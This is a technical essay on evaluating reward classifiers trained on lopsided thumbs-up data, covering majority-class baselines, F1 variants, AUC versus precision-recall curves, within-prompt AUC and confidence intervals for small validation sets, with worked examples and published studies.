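The random baseline in *MoVa* (2025), a paper on classifying the moral values expressed in text, is easier to beat than a baseline that always answers "positive". It guesses "positive" as often as positives occur in the data, so its precision, recall and F1 all equal the base rate. On the task of labelling texts for the value of liberty, 19% of the labels were positive, so the random baseline's F1 was 0.19. Always answering "positive" would have given 0.32. With 80% positive labels, random guessing would give an F1 of 0.80 and always answering "positive" would give 0.889, so a classifier with an F1 of 0.85 would beat the first baseline but not the second.

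Jekel and Haftka (2018), in *Classifying Online Dating Profiles on Tinder Using FaceNet Facial Embeddings*, trained models to predict which dating profiles one man would like. He reviewed 8,545 profiles and liked 28% of them. They note that a model that predicted "dislike" for every profile would be 72% accurate, with 100% accuracy on the dislikes and 0% on the likes.

Their logistic regression was 65% accurate after training on just 20 profiles, well above a coin toss but well below the constant predictor's 72%. It had still learned something, since they report that it classified about 70% of the likes and 60% of the dislikes correctly, for a balanced accuracy of 0.65. With about 80 training profiles, accuracy reached 73%, one point above the constant predictor, and further profiles improved it only marginally. Models trained on most of the profiles had AUCs of up to 0.83. Judging these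 models by how far their accuracy exceeded 72% would therefore have wrongly suggested that they were nearly worthless.

### The positive class and averaged F1

F1 has a good reputation on imbalanced data because researchers in many fields make the rare class the positive one. In medicine, as Chicco and Jurman note, "positive" usually means ill. A model that calls everyone healthy has no true positives and an F1 of 0. A model that never predicted a heart on Meta's messages would also have an F1 of 0, despite being 99.9% accurate.

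Thumbs-up data reverse the situation, because "liked" is both the natural positive label and the common one. Two invented cases in Chicco and Jurman show the effect on F1. Each has 100 patients and a classifier that is 90% accurate because it does well on the majority. In the first case, 91 patients are ill, the classifier recognises none of the nine healthy ones, and its F1 is 0.95. In the second, only 11 are ill, the classifier finds two of them, and its F1 is 0.29.

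A developer can avoid choosing a positive class by computing F1 once for each class and averaging the two. For the constant predictor, F1 with thumbs-down as the positive class is 0, since it never finds one. Macro-averaged F1 gives both classes equal weight, so the constant predictor has

$$\text{macro } F_1 = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{2p}{1+p} + 0\right) = \frac{p}{1+p}$$

which never exceeds 0.5. Weighted F1 instead weights each class by its share of the data and comes to $2p^2/(1+p)$. This climbs back towards 1 as the data become more lopsided, reaching 0.853 with 90% thumbs-up and 0.926 with 95%.

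| Fifty-rating example | Always "liked" | Classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| F1, thumbs-up as positive | 0.889 | 0.872 |
| F1, thumbs-down as positive | 0 | 0.545 |
| Macro F1 | 0.444 | 0.709 |
| Weighted F1 | 0.711 | 0.807 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.50 | 0.725 |
| MCC | 0 (by convention) | 0.42 |
| AUC | 0.50 | 0.75 |

If a paper reports "F1" without further detail, the score could be any of the four versions in this table. These range from 0.545 to 0.872 for the classifier and from 0 to 0.889 for the constant predictor.

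### Recognising a constant predictor in published figures

A model that always predicts the positive class has a recall of 1 and a precision equal to its accuracy. Its F1 is $2a/(1+a)$, where $a$ is the accuracy. A reader who sees an accuracy of 0.80, a precision of 0.80, a recall of 1.00 and an F1 of 0.89 in a results table can be sure that the model predicted the positive class every time. If the majority class is negative, a model that always predicts it has an accuracy equal to that class's share of the data, and its recall and F1 are both 0.

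Often a paper gives only accuracy and F1, and even these two reveal a good deal. The share of wrong predictions is $1-a$. Putting this into the formula for F1 and solving for the true negatives gives

$$\frac{TN}{N} = a - \frac{F_1\,(1-a)}{2\,(1-F_1)}$$

For the classifier in the example, with an accuracy of 0.80 and an F1 of 0.872, the result is 0.12. Multiplied by fifty ratings, that makes the six bad answers it caught. If F1 equals $2a/(1+a)$, the result is 0, so the model did not correctly reject a single answer. No model with accuracy $a$ can have a higher F1 than this. (The formula needs F1 for the positive class, not an average, and fails if the model makes no mistakes.)

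When F1 is high, rounded scores don't show exactly how many true negatives a model had. Chicco and Jurman's classifier, with an accuracy of 0.90 and a rounded F1 of 0.95, had none, but the same scores are possible with up to four true negatives per hundred cases. The classifier labelled one of the 91 ill patients as healthy, so its recall was 0.99 instead of 1. A near-constant model like this is probably more common than a perfectly constant one, and a reader who looks only for a recall of 1 will miss it.

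These checks apply to predictions at one cut-off. A model can put every case on the same side of the 0.5 cut-off and still rank the cases well, as with the simulated patients in the previous section. An AUC near 0.5 would make it much more likely that the model had learned nothing.

### A legal reward model that almost always chose "Yes"

In *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026) found that one of their own models almost always predicted the same class. They wanted reward models that favour legal answers supported by the documents at hand. One of their tests used 500 yes/no questions from Housing Statute QA, a dataset about housing law in US states. For each question, the model scored the conclusion that the statute supports and the opposite conclusion, and it was right if it scored the supported one higher. One conclusion always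 amounts to "Yes" and the other to "No", so the test works like a yes/no classification.

The model was Ministral-8B, an open language model with about eight billion parameters. It scored each response by the log probability it assigned to the text. Before any tuning, it chose "Yes" almost every time. Franzone and colleagues then trained it with DPO on pairs of better and worse answers, some about general topics and some about criminal law in Victoria, Australia.

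| Ministral-8B on Housing Statute QA | Before tuning | After tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on "Yes" questions | 100% | 60.7% |
| Accuracy on "No" questions | 0.3% | 74.2% |
| Balanced accuracy | 50.2% | 67.4% |
| Headline accuracy | 54.2% | 70.4% |

The overall accuracy published for the untuned model doesn't fit the other figures. Overall accuracy is the average of the accuracies on "Yes" and "No" questions, weighted by the number of each. The percentages published for the tuned model match only one split of 500 questions, 140 "Yes" and 360 "No", with 85 and 267 of them right. That makes 352 out of 500, or 70.4%. On the same split, the untuned model would have got all 140 "Yes" questions and one "No" question right, an accuracy of 28.2%.

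No other split of 500 questions can produce the 54.2% either. An accuracy of 0.3% on the "No" questions means the model got one right out of between 286 and 400. That leaves at most 214 "Yes" questions, so the overall accuracy could not have exceeded 43%. Franzone and colleagues don't report the number of "Yes" and "No" questions or explain the discrepancy. Perhaps the headline and class-wise figures come from different samples or scoring methods. Without an explanation, the 16-point gain in headline accuracy is hard to interpret. The 17-point gain in balanced accuracy is more reliable because it follows from the class-wise figures alone, but it still depends on those figures being right.

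If the split was 140 to 360, a model that always chose "No" would have been 72% accurate, slightly better than the tuned model. Its F1 with "No" as the positive class would also have been higher, at 0.837 compared with 0.783. Franzone and colleagues compare their models with the 50% accuracy of random guessing, which is much easier to beat.

The untuned model happened to favour the rarer answer, so a correctly calculated overall accuracy would have exposed its weakness. If there had been 360 "Yes" questions and 140 "No" questions, the same tendency would have given it an accuracy of about 72%. Tuning would then have appeared to make the model worse, lowering its accuracy to about 64%, even though the accuracies on each class, before and after tuning, would have been the same as with the actual mix of questions.

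The surplus of "No" answers probably comes from how Zheng, Guha and colleagues (2025) built the dataset in *A Reasoning-Focused Legal Retrieval Benchmark*. Many of its 6,853 questions began as multiple-choice questions, such as which kinds of landlord a state's eviction law covers. They turned every option into a separate yes/no question, and each option that didn't apply became a "No". In their tests, GPT-4o-mini answered 71.7% of the questions correctly when given retrieved passages. If "No" were as common in the full dataset as it seems to be among the 500, always answering "No" would score as well.

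### What if real use has the same mix?

A constant predictor's high accuracy is defensible. If people like 80% of the answers in real use, a model that always predicts "liked" will be right 80% of the time. Balanced accuracy describes a population with equal numbers of good and bad answers, which the developer may never encounter. Plain accuracy is the right figure for someone who only wants to know what share of predictions will be correct and for whom all mistakes are equally bad.

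But the share of ratings that are favourable can differ from the share of answers that users liked. In the earlier example, 80% of the ratings were favourable, but users liked only 60% of the answers. Although both models are 80% accurate on the ratings, the constant predictor would be only 60% accurate over all the answers. If the classifier did as well on each class as it did in the validation set, it would be right about 85% of the liked answers and 60% of the disliked ones, an accuracy of 75%.

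Accuracy also counts every mistake equally, even when one kind is worse than the other. Jekel and Haftka note that how much weight each class should have depends on the user, since some care more about finding the profiles they like than about avoiding the others. For a chatbot, letting a harmful answer through may be far worse than rejecting a good one. In the fifty-rating example, the constant predictor and the classifier each make ten mistakes, so they have the same accuracy. The constant predictor lets through ten harmful answers, while the classifier lets through four and rejects six good ones. If letting a harmful answer through counts three times as much, the constant predictor's weighted total is 30 and the classifier's is 4 × 3 + 6 = 18. If rejecting a good answer counts three times as much instead, the totals are 10 and 22, and the constant predictor is the better choice.

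Even when the class mix and error costs justify always predicting the majority label, a reward model still has to distinguish between answers. A constant predictor can't help choose the best of four answers at any base rate, because it gives all four the same score. The developer also learns nothing new from the accuracy of 0.80, because it equals the share of thumbs-up labels, which can be counted without training a model.

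## Does AUC avoid the problem of lopsided classes?

A constant predictor has an AUC of 0.5 at any base rate, which is a good reason to prefer AUC to accuracy or F1 on lopsided data. Because AUC always compares one answer from each class, it depends only on how the scores are spread within each class, and drawing more answers from one class leaves its expected value where it was. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, confirmed this with simulated classifiers at five levels of skill. They drew scores for 1,000 positives and 1,000 negatives, then repeated the exercise with 10,000 negatives, and the AUCs stayed the same. (An AUC computed from only ten thumbs-down can still land far from its expected value by chance.)

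However, the added answers have to resemble the ones already there. Suppose the developer in the fifty-rating example adds ten thumbs-down for gibberish, and the classifier scores all ten below every liked answer. The 400 old pairs have an AUC of 0.75 and the 400 new ones an AUC of 1, so the overall figure rises to 0.875 although the classifier is no better. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, measured a similar effect on a correlation. A language model's scores for chatbot answers had a correlation of 0.47 with reference scores, and adding deliberately unhelpful answers to the test raised it to 0.82.

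### Good ranking, useless labels

Suppose a reward classifier gives ten answers these probabilities of being liked:

| Probability | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating | up | up | up | up | up | up | up | down | up | down |

With a cut-off of 0.5, the model predicts "liked" for all ten answers. Its accuracy is 0.80 and its balanced accuracy is 0.50, the same as a constant predictor's. But only one of the 16 pairs of a liked and a disliked answer is in the wrong order (the liked answer scores 0.70 and the disliked one 0.74), so the AUC is 15/16 = 0.94. Moving the cut-off to 0.75 would classify both disliked answers correctly but misclassify one liked answer, for an accuracy of 0.90. That figure is optimistic because it is measured on the same ten answers used to choose the cut-off.

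When 80% of the training labels are thumbs-up, it is hard for an answer to score below a cut-off of 0.5. With no information about an answer, the odds that it is liked are 4 to 1. To bring those odds below even, the answer must have features that are more than four times as common among disliked answers as among liked ones. Many mediocre answers will lower the odds but still score above 0.5.

So a model may have learned something even if its confusion matrix has an empty column. The matrix doesn't show which example scored higher in any pair drawn from the two classes, so the AUC could be anything from 0 to 1. A reader needs the AUC or the scores themselves to tell whether the model learned anything.

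### Rare positives and false alarms

The reverse can also happen, with a respectable AUC and flags that are nearly all wrong. Suppose a developer wants to flag bad answers for a person to review, so that "bad" is now the positive class. The classifier flags 67% of the bad answers (its true-positive rate, or TPR) and 15% of the good ones (its false-positive rate, or FPR). If the scores in each class follow bell curves of equal width, a classifier with these rates has an AUC of about 0.85. The share of flags that are right is the precision, and with a base rate of $\pi$ it is

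$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi\,\text{TPR}}{\pi\,\text{TPR} + (1-\pi)\,\text{FPR}}$$

For 100,000 answers this gives:

| Share of bad answers | Bad answers flagged | Good answers flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 33,500 | 7,500 | 82% |
| 20% | 13,400 | 12,000 | 53% |
| 10% | 6,700 | 13,500 | 33% |
| 1% | 670 | 14,850 | 4% |
| 0.1% | 67 | 14,985 | 0.4% |

A flag multiplies the odds that an answer is bad by 0.67/0.15, or about 4.5, at any base rate. If one answer in a thousand is bad, a flag raises the odds from 1 to 999 to about 1 to 224. For half the flags to be correct at that base rate, the classifier would have to flag only 0.067% of good answers while still catching 67% of bad ones.

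One of Saito and Rehmsmeier's simulated classifiers kept an AUC of 0.8 when the number of negatives increased tenfold, but its precision at one cut-off fell from about 75% to about 25%. It found 500 of the 1,000 positives in both cases, while its false alarms rose from 160 to 1,600.

Whether low precision matters depends on how the developer uses the scores. It would ruin a review queue by filling it with false positives, but it does little harm when choosing the best of four replies, because nothing needs to be flagged. Meta's heart-emoji classifier had an AUC of 0.85, but only about 0.1% of messages received a heart, so it would have predicted individual hearts very poorly at most cut-offs. Han and colleagues used it to rank replies instead.

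### The dispute over precision-recall curves

Many researchers respond to this problem by reporting AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, which plots precision against recall for every cut-off. They usually compute it as average precision. In a large sample, random scores have an expected AUPRC close to the base rate, so this chance level falls as positives become rarer.

Saito and Rehmsmeier recommend the precision-recall curve for judging a finished model on imbalanced data. Their best evidence is a test of five programs that look for the genes of microRNAs, small molecules that regulate other genes, among candidates from a roundworm's genome. There were 111 positives and 13,444 negatives, so random scores would have an AUPRC of just under 0.01. The program RNAmicro had the highest AUC, 0.886, but an AUPRC of only 0.054. MiRFinder had a lower AUC, 0.772, but a higher AUPRC,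 0.106. Someone who could check only the top few candidates might well have been better off with MiRFinder.

Other researchers treat AUPRC as the better measure whenever classes are unequal. Wever, Symul and colleagues (2021), in *As easy as APC*, used it for predicting deaths in intensive care, where 86% of the cases belonged to the majority class, because they argued it more accurately shows how a model handles the minority class. Their models had AUCs of about 0.85 and AUPRCs of 0.50 to 0.55. The lower AUPRCs don't by themselves show worse performance, because random scores would get an AUPRC of about 0.14, compared with an AUC of 0.5.

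McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, reject the general claim. (AUROC is another name for AUC.) They searched more than 1.5 million papers and found 424 that made it. Of these, 167 cited no source, and another 135 cited only works that don't actually make the claim. Their own argument starts from a pair of formulas. Draw a positive example at random and call its score $t$. Let $\text{FPR}(t)$ be the share of negatives that score above $t$, and $Q(t)$ the share of all examples that do. Then

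$$\text{AUC} = 1 - E\big[\text{FPR}(t)\big], \qquad \text{AUPRC} = 1 - (1-\pi)\,E\!\left[\frac{\text{FPR}(t)}{Q(t)}\right]$$

The AUPRC formula follows from Bayes' rule. Among the examples above $t$, a share $(1-\pi)\,\text{FPR}(t)/Q(t)$ are negatives, and precision is one minus that share. Both metrics fall when negatives rank above positives. AUPRC also divides by $Q(t)$, which is tiny near the top of the ranking, so mistakes there lower AUPRC far more than mistakes further down.

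To see how much more, treat thumbs-down as the positive class in the fifty-rating example and rank the answers from most to least likely to be disliked. Suppose a liked answer stands directly above a disliked one, in places $k$ and $k+1$, with $m$ other disliked answers higher up. Swapping the two puts one more pair in order, so AUC rises by 1/400 = 0.0025 wherever they stand. With $n_+$ positives, average precision rises by

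$$\frac{m+1}{n_+\,k(k+1)}$$

In places 1 and 2 that is 0.05. In places 30 and 31, with eight disliked answers above them, it is about 0.001.

McDermott and colleagues state as a theorem that correcting a higher mistake always raises AUPRC more than correcting a lower one, which is slightly too strong. In a ranking of five negatives, four positives, a negative and a positive, in that order, correcting the mistake in places 5 and 6 raises average precision by 0.007, while correcting the one in places 10 and 11 raises it by 0.009. But the denominator grows with the square of $k$, so corrections near the top usually raise average precision more. This emphasis on the top has nothing to do with class imbalance as such, which is their main point.

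AUPRC can also favour some groups of examples over others. McDermott and colleagues consider two groups with different base rates and a model whose probabilities are accurate for the group with fewer positives. As the share of positives in that group approaches zero, the correction that raises AUPRC most is almost certain to be in the other group. For a reward classifier, the groups could be kinds of conversation. Hearts were more common in companionship chats, so a developer who used AUPRC to choose between versions of a heart classifier might favour improvements on those chats over improvements on factual questions.

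In their simulations, positives made up 5% of one group and 1% of the other. They repeatedly shuffled the scores at random, by up to three places, and kept the best of 15 shuffles. Choosing the best by AUPRC improved ranking in the group with more positives and worsened it in the other, while choosing by AUC improved it in both. In tests on four real datasets, comparing groups by sex and race, the effect was mixed where the groups had similar base rates and grew as the base rates diverged. The correlation between the difference in base rates and the size of the effect was high, at 0.905, but it rests on only eight comparisons.

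The disagreement is narrower than the papers' titles suggest. Saito and Rehmsmeier discuss how to judge a finished model on data that resemble its real use, where a user can take precision as an estimate of how many flagged cases will be true positives. McDermott and colleagues are mostly concerned with choosing between models, and they too recommend AUPRC when false alarms are expensive and only the top-ranked items matter, as in picking molecules for drug trials. They recommend AUC when missing a positive is the worse mistake, as in cancer screening, and screening for harmful chatbot answers seems closer to that case.

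A high AUPRC is easy to get when thumbs-up, the more common class, is the positive class. For the ten answers in the earlier table, average precision is 0.99 with "liked" as positive and 0.83 with "disliked" as positive. Random scores would average about 0.84 and 0.37 respectively, which are above the base rates of 0.80 and 0.20 because there are only ten answers. AUC is 0.94 either way.

### Easy prompts and better answers

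A reward model usually has to choose among answers to the same prompt, and the training methods that use it mostly depend on that comparison too. But AUC pools answers to different prompts. Suppose people rate ten answers to each of two prompts. Prompt A is easy, and they like nine answers and dislike one. Prompt B is hard, and they like three and dislike seven. A classifier that recognises which prompt is easy but ignores the answers could give all ten answers to A the same score and all ten answers to B a lower one.

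| Liked answer | Disliked answer | Pairs | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| from A | from A | 9 | 4.5 (all ties) |
| from A | from B | 63 | 63 |
| from B | from A | 3 | 0 |
| from B | from B | 21 | 10.5 (all ties) |
| Total | | 96 | 78 |

The pooled AUC is 78/96 = 0.81, but the AUC within each prompt is 0.5, so the classifier does not help choose an answer to either prompt.

Pooling can also make a good model look bad. A classifier could rank the answers to each prompt perfectly but score every answer to B above every answer to A. It would get the 63 pairs of a liked answer to A and a disliked answer to B wrong, and the other 33 right. Its pooled AUC would be 0.34, worse than guessing, although its AUC within each prompt would be 1.

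In this example, 30 of the 96 pairs compare two answers to the same prompt. That share shrinks quickly as prompts are added, and ordinary thumbs-up data may contain no such pairs, because a chatbot usually shows one answer to each prompt. If the fifty ratings in the running example belong to fifty different prompts, all 400 pairs used to calculate the AUC of 0.75 compare answers to different prompts. This may have raised the AUC of Meta's heart classifier. Users often left hearts when saying goodbye, so a model could raise its AUC by recognising the end of a conversation, regardless of the reply's quality.

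Landesberg measured this gap with correlations on 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. GPT-5 scored four answers to each prompt from 0 to 100. Its scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores over all answers, but 0.27 after subtracting each prompt's average from both sets of scores. Differences between prompts accounted for 74% of the variance in GPT-5's scores and 81% in the reference scores. GPT-5 also used only about 20 distinct scores, so two thirds of the pairs within a prompt were ties. If ties count as half right, as they do in AUC, GPT-5 ordered 55% of pairs correctly, only slightly better than the 50% expected from guessing.

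The gap was smaller on 512 mathematics problems with 32 answers each, where the correlation was 0.38 overall and 0.30 within prompts. These answers were labelled right or wrong, which is closer to thumbs-up and thumbs-down. Only 30% of the variance in the labels lay between prompts, so recognising easy problems could raise the overall correlation less. In a separate test on Chatbot Arena prompts, the overall correlation was higher than the within-prompt correlation for all five judges, though the best judge, GPT-5.2, still reached 0.70 within prompts.

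### Measuring AUC within prompts

The direct remedy is to count only pairs of answers to the same prompt. This excludes every prompt whose answers all have the same label, which is a large share of prompts when 80% of labels are thumbs-up. If labels were independent, only 32% of prompts with two rated answers would have both a thumbs-up and a thumbs-down, compared with 59% of prompts with four. The real shares would be lower because some prompts are easier than others.

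*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses a benchmark with 32 answers to each prompt, which automatic checks label correct or incorrect. The team dropped most prompts where fewer than 10% or more than 90% of the answers were correct. Before computing AUC, they rescaled the scores for each prompt so that the lowest became 0 and the highest became 1. A model therefore can't raise its AUC by giving every answer to an easy prompt a higher score.

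The rescaled AUC still compares answers across prompts, so it isn't quite a within-prompt AUC. Suppose one prompt has liked answers scored 1 and 0.5 and a disliked one scored 0, while another has a liked answer scored 1 and disliked ones scored 0.9 and 0. The answers to each prompt are ranked perfectly, but the pooled AUC is 8/9 because the liked answer at 0.5 falls below the disliked one at 0.9.

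Frick and colleagues also drew five pairs of answers for each prompt, one correct and one incorrect, and counted how often a reward model scored the correct one higher. Apart from ties, this accuracy is expected to equal the AUC within each prompt, averaged over prompts. The best model, Athene-RM-70B, averaged 0.69 over five subjects, with 0.79 in mathematics and 0.59 on a set of difficult science questions.

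### When pooling is the right test

Sometimes a developer does need to compare answers to different prompts, for example to discard every answer below a fixed score. *WildReward* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) used pooled AUC for this reason. It trained a reward model on 186,000 chatbot replies, with labels that a language model inferred mostly from what the user wrote next. On 948 held-out replies labelled positive or negative, the reward model had a clearly higher AUC than several conventional reward models trained on pairs. Yet seven of the eight conventional models in the study beat it on RewardBench, a standard test that compares answers to the same prompt.

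Models trained on pairs can be expected to have a low pooled AUC, because the Bradley-Terry loss depends only on score differences within a pair and doesn't keep scores at the same level from one prompt to the next. But the test also suited WildReward, because the test labels came from much the same process as WildReward's training labels. A model could do well on the test by learning which conversations tend to end in complaints.

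Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, examined whether differences between prompts are useful information or noise. In HelpSteer2, a set of human ratings, the average rating hardly varied from prompt to prompt, but differences between prompts made up 34% to 64% of the variance in six reward models' scores. A pooled AUC on those ratings would reflect both the models' ability to rank answers and differences in average score between prompts that are nearly absent from the human ratings.

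In HelpSteer, an older dataset, about a quarter of the variance in human ratings was between prompts, and the models' score levels helped identify better answers. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski kept the 30% of answers with the highest scores across all prompts. These answers had average helpfulness ratings of 3.20 to 3.33 on a scale from 0 to 4, compared with 2.83 for a random choice. The researchers then subtracted from each score the model's average score for other answers to the same prompt. The rankings within each prompt stayed the same, but the average rating of the kept answers fell by 0.07 to 0.33 points.

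They also trained small reward models that differed only in whether the loss included each prompt's average rating. Of the 1.7-billion-parameter versions, the one trained without it ordered slightly more pairs of answers to the same prompt correctly (76.1% against 75.3%), but the answers it selected across prompts had an average rating 0.118 points lower. This difference may not matter for training. A preliminary experiment fine-tuned language models on data filtered with and without subtracting the prompt's average, and found no difference in the results.

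## How far can a figure from a very small validation set be trusted?

In the fifty-rating example, the accuracy of 0.80 and the AUC of 0.75 are estimates of how well the classifier would do on all the ratings that users might leave. Another fifty ratings would give somewhat different figures. If the true accuracy is 0.80, about one set of fifty ratings in five will show an accuracy below 0.74 or above 0.86 by chance.

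A confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range. A 95% interval comes from a method that captures the true value in 95% of samples. Published results often lack one. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) cites a review of more than 400 benchmark papers, only 16% of which reported any statistics.

### Intervals for accuracy

The usual textbook interval, the Wald interval, extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the observed accuracy $\hat p$:

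$$\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}}$$

For 40 correct predictions out of 50, this formula gives an interval of 0.69 to 0.91. It relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), which says that averages of many observations roughly follow a bell curve. It fails when there are few observations or when nearly all the predictions are correct. If the classifier had judged all ten thumbs-down correctly, the interval would run from 1 to 1, wrongly implying that ten ratings are enough to be certain it never misses a bad answer.

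Wilson's interval avoids this problem. It contains every possible true accuracy $p$ that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed one, and it calculates the standard error from $p$ instead of $\hat p$. Solving for $p$ gives

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96$$

For ten right out of ten, this interval runs from 0.72 to 1. For the classifier in the example it gives:

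| Metric | Observed | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 40/50 = 0.80 | 0.67 to 0.89 |
| Recall (accuracy on thumbs-up) | 34/40 = 0.85 | 0.71 to 0.93 |
| Accuracy on thumbs-down | 6/10 = 0.60 | 0.31 to 0.83 |

The classifier may catch fewer than a third of bad answers or more than four fifths. The interval for overall accuracy is much narrower only because forty of the fifty ratings are thumbs-up.

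Balanced accuracy inherits the uncertainty of the smaller class. One way to get its interval is to combine the two Wilson intervals. The lower limits for recall and for accuracy on thumbs-down are 0.141 and 0.287 below the observed values, so the lower limit for balanced accuracy is

$$0.725 - \tfrac{1}{2}\sqrt{0.141^2 + 0.287^2} = 0.57$$

The same calculation with the upper limits gives 0.85. The ten thumbs-down account for 88% of the variance of balanced accuracy. Adding 40 more thumbs-up would reduce its standard error only from 0.082 to 0.080, while adding ten more thumbs-down would reduce it to 0.062.

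### Which intervals work below 100 items?

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that error bars based on the central limit theorem suit benchmarks with thousands of examples but are usually far too narrow for small ones. The alternatives they recommend include Bayesian intervals, which combine the data with a prior assumption about the likely values. Dobriban (2025) notes their condition in the review *Statistical Methods in Generative AI*: the developer must be able to choose a suitable prior. The choice between Wilson and Bayesian intervals hardly matters in this example, because a prior that treats every accuracy as equally likely also gives an interval of 0.31 to 0.83 for six right out of ten.

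Arawjo used simulations to compare eleven methods of calculating 95% intervals. The simulations drew samples of yes/no results with known success rates between 2% and 98%, 2,000 times per setting, and counted how often each method's interval contained the true rate. Arawjo also drew small samples from large sets of real benchmark results and treated the full set's average as the truth.

| Method | 15 items | 50 items | 100 items | 15 items, real data |
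|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson | 95.6% | 95.2% | 94.6% | 96.1% |
| Jeffreys (Bayesian) | 96.3% | 94.7% | 95.1% | 95.3% |
| Wald | 69.1% | 87.5% | 91.3% | 84.9% |
| Percentile bootstrap | 69.4% | 87.8% | 91.4% | 85.5% |
| BCa bootstrap | 67.8% | 87.9% | 92.9% | 83.2% |

The bootstrap is popular because it works for almost any metric. To bootstrap an accuracy, a developer draws fifty ratings from the original fifty with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all, and calculates the accuracy of this new set. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the percentile interval. (BCa is a version that corrects for bias and skew.)

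Bootstrap resampling can't produce a kind of mistake that the sample doesn't contain. When the true success rate is 98%, 74% of samples of 15 items contain no failures. Every resample then has an accuracy of 1, and the interval has zero width. Arawjo strongly advises against bootstrap intervals below 100 items, after finding them too narrow in nearly every case. One variant, the smooth bootstrap, maintained its coverage on scores with more than two values, but its intervals became wider than necessary.

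The table's averages probably understate how well the bootstrap would work for the example's overall accuracy, because seven of the twelve simulated success rates were at most 10% or at least 90%, where the method is weakest. On real data with 50 items, its coverage was 93.6%, close to the target. The warning still applies fully to the ten thumbs-down items, especially if the classifier gets nine or ten of them right.

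Arawjo's Python package, evalstats, uses Wilson intervals for yes/no data and prints no statistics for fewer than 15 items. Arawjo chose this cutoff partly because false positives were hardest to control at 15 items without losing the ability to detect real differences, and partly because it had to be set somewhere. A developer who used the package to analyse the ten thumbs-down ratings separately would get no interval. The Wilson interval for those ratings, 0.31 to 0.83, is still valid, but it is too wide to tell us much.

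### Is the classifier better than a constant predictor?

The constant predictor's accuracy is also 0.80, so it has the same interval of 0.67 to 0.89. The two intervals are a poor way to compare the models, because both models were tested on the same fifty ratings. If the sample contains unusually many thumbs-up, both accuracies are likely to be higher.

McNemar's test uses only the ratings that one model gets right and the other gets wrong. In the example, the classifier alone is right about six thumbs-down, and the constant predictor alone is right about six thumbs-up. If the models had the same true accuracy, each of these twelve disagreements would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. Six each is the most even result possible, so the exact test gives a p-value of 1. (The p-value is the chance of a result at least this uneven if the models are equally accurate.)

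With only ten thumbs-down, it is very hard to beat the constant predictor convincingly on accuracy. If a classifier catches all ten bad answers and wrongly rejects three good ones, its accuracy is 0.94 against 0.80. But the two disagree on only thirteen answers, and the classifier being right on ten of them gives a p-value of 0.09. A classifier that wrongly rejects three or more of the forty liked answers therefore cannot beat the constant predictor at the usual 0.05 level.

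There is still good evidence that the original classifier's predictions are related to people's ratings, even though there is no evidence that they improve accuracy. It predicted "not liked" twelve times, and six of those predictions fell on the ten thumbs-down. If it had spread those twelve predictions over the fifty ratings at random, it would have had only a 0.7% chance of hitting at least six thumbs-down.

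The same test can compare two trained models. Suppose a second version of the classifier gets 44 of the fifty ratings right instead of 40, because it corrects five mistakes and makes one new one. The p-value for a split of five to one is 0.22, so the rise from 0.80 to 0.88 could easily be luck. The rise would be even weaker evidence if the developer had picked the second version as the best of many.

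An interval for the difference is more informative than a p-value. Bonett and Price's method adds one to each count of disagreements and two to the number of ratings, then applies a Wald-type formula. If $b$ ratings favour one model and $c$ favour the other, the interval is

$$(\tilde b - \tilde c) \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\tilde b + \tilde c - (\tilde b - \tilde c)^2}{n+2}}, \qquad \tilde b = \frac{b+1}{n+2}, \quad \tilde c = \frac{c+1}{n+2}$$

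For the classifier and the constant predictor, this gives an interval of −0.14 to 0.14, so the classifier's true accuracy could be anywhere from 14 points lower than the constant predictor's to 14 points higher. For the two versions of the classifier, the interval is −0.03 to 0.18.

In Arawjo's simulations of paired yes/no data, Bonett and Price's interval had at least 90% coverage in every setting, while the percentile bootstrap averaged 83% with 50 items. The Bayesian method that Bowyer and colleagues recommend for paired data did nearly as well as Bonett and Price's, but its worst-case coverage was slightly lower and its performance deteriorated above about 125 items. Bonett and Price's interval is conservative, with an average coverage of 97.5% at 50 items, so it will miss some real differences.

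Arawjo also tried the methods on a real task in which a small language model sorted 120 support tickets into categories under eight prompts. Choosing the prompt that scored highest on 20 random tickets would miss the best prompt 43% of the time. After adjusting for the 28 possible comparisons, evalstats could rule out even the worst prompt in only 3% of such samples, compared with 97% of samples of 80 tickets.

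### An interval for F1

The standard error of accuracy has a simple formula because accuracy divides the number of correct predictions by the number of ratings, which is fixed in advance. F1 has no equally simple formula because its denominator, $2TP + FP + FN$, also changes from sample to sample, and true positives appear in both the numerator and the denominator.

A change of scale makes the problem manageable. Let $F^*$ be the share of true positives among all ratings except the true negatives:

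$$F^* = \frac{TP}{TP+FP+FN}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2F^*}{1+F^*}$$

In the example, $F^*$ is 34 out of 44, where 44 is the number of ratings that are not true negatives. If that number is treated as fixed, $F^*$ is an ordinary proportion, and Wilson's formula gives an interval of 0.63 to 0.87. Converting the two limits back to F1 gives an interval of 0.77 to 0.93. The constant predictor's F1 of 0.889 is well inside this interval.

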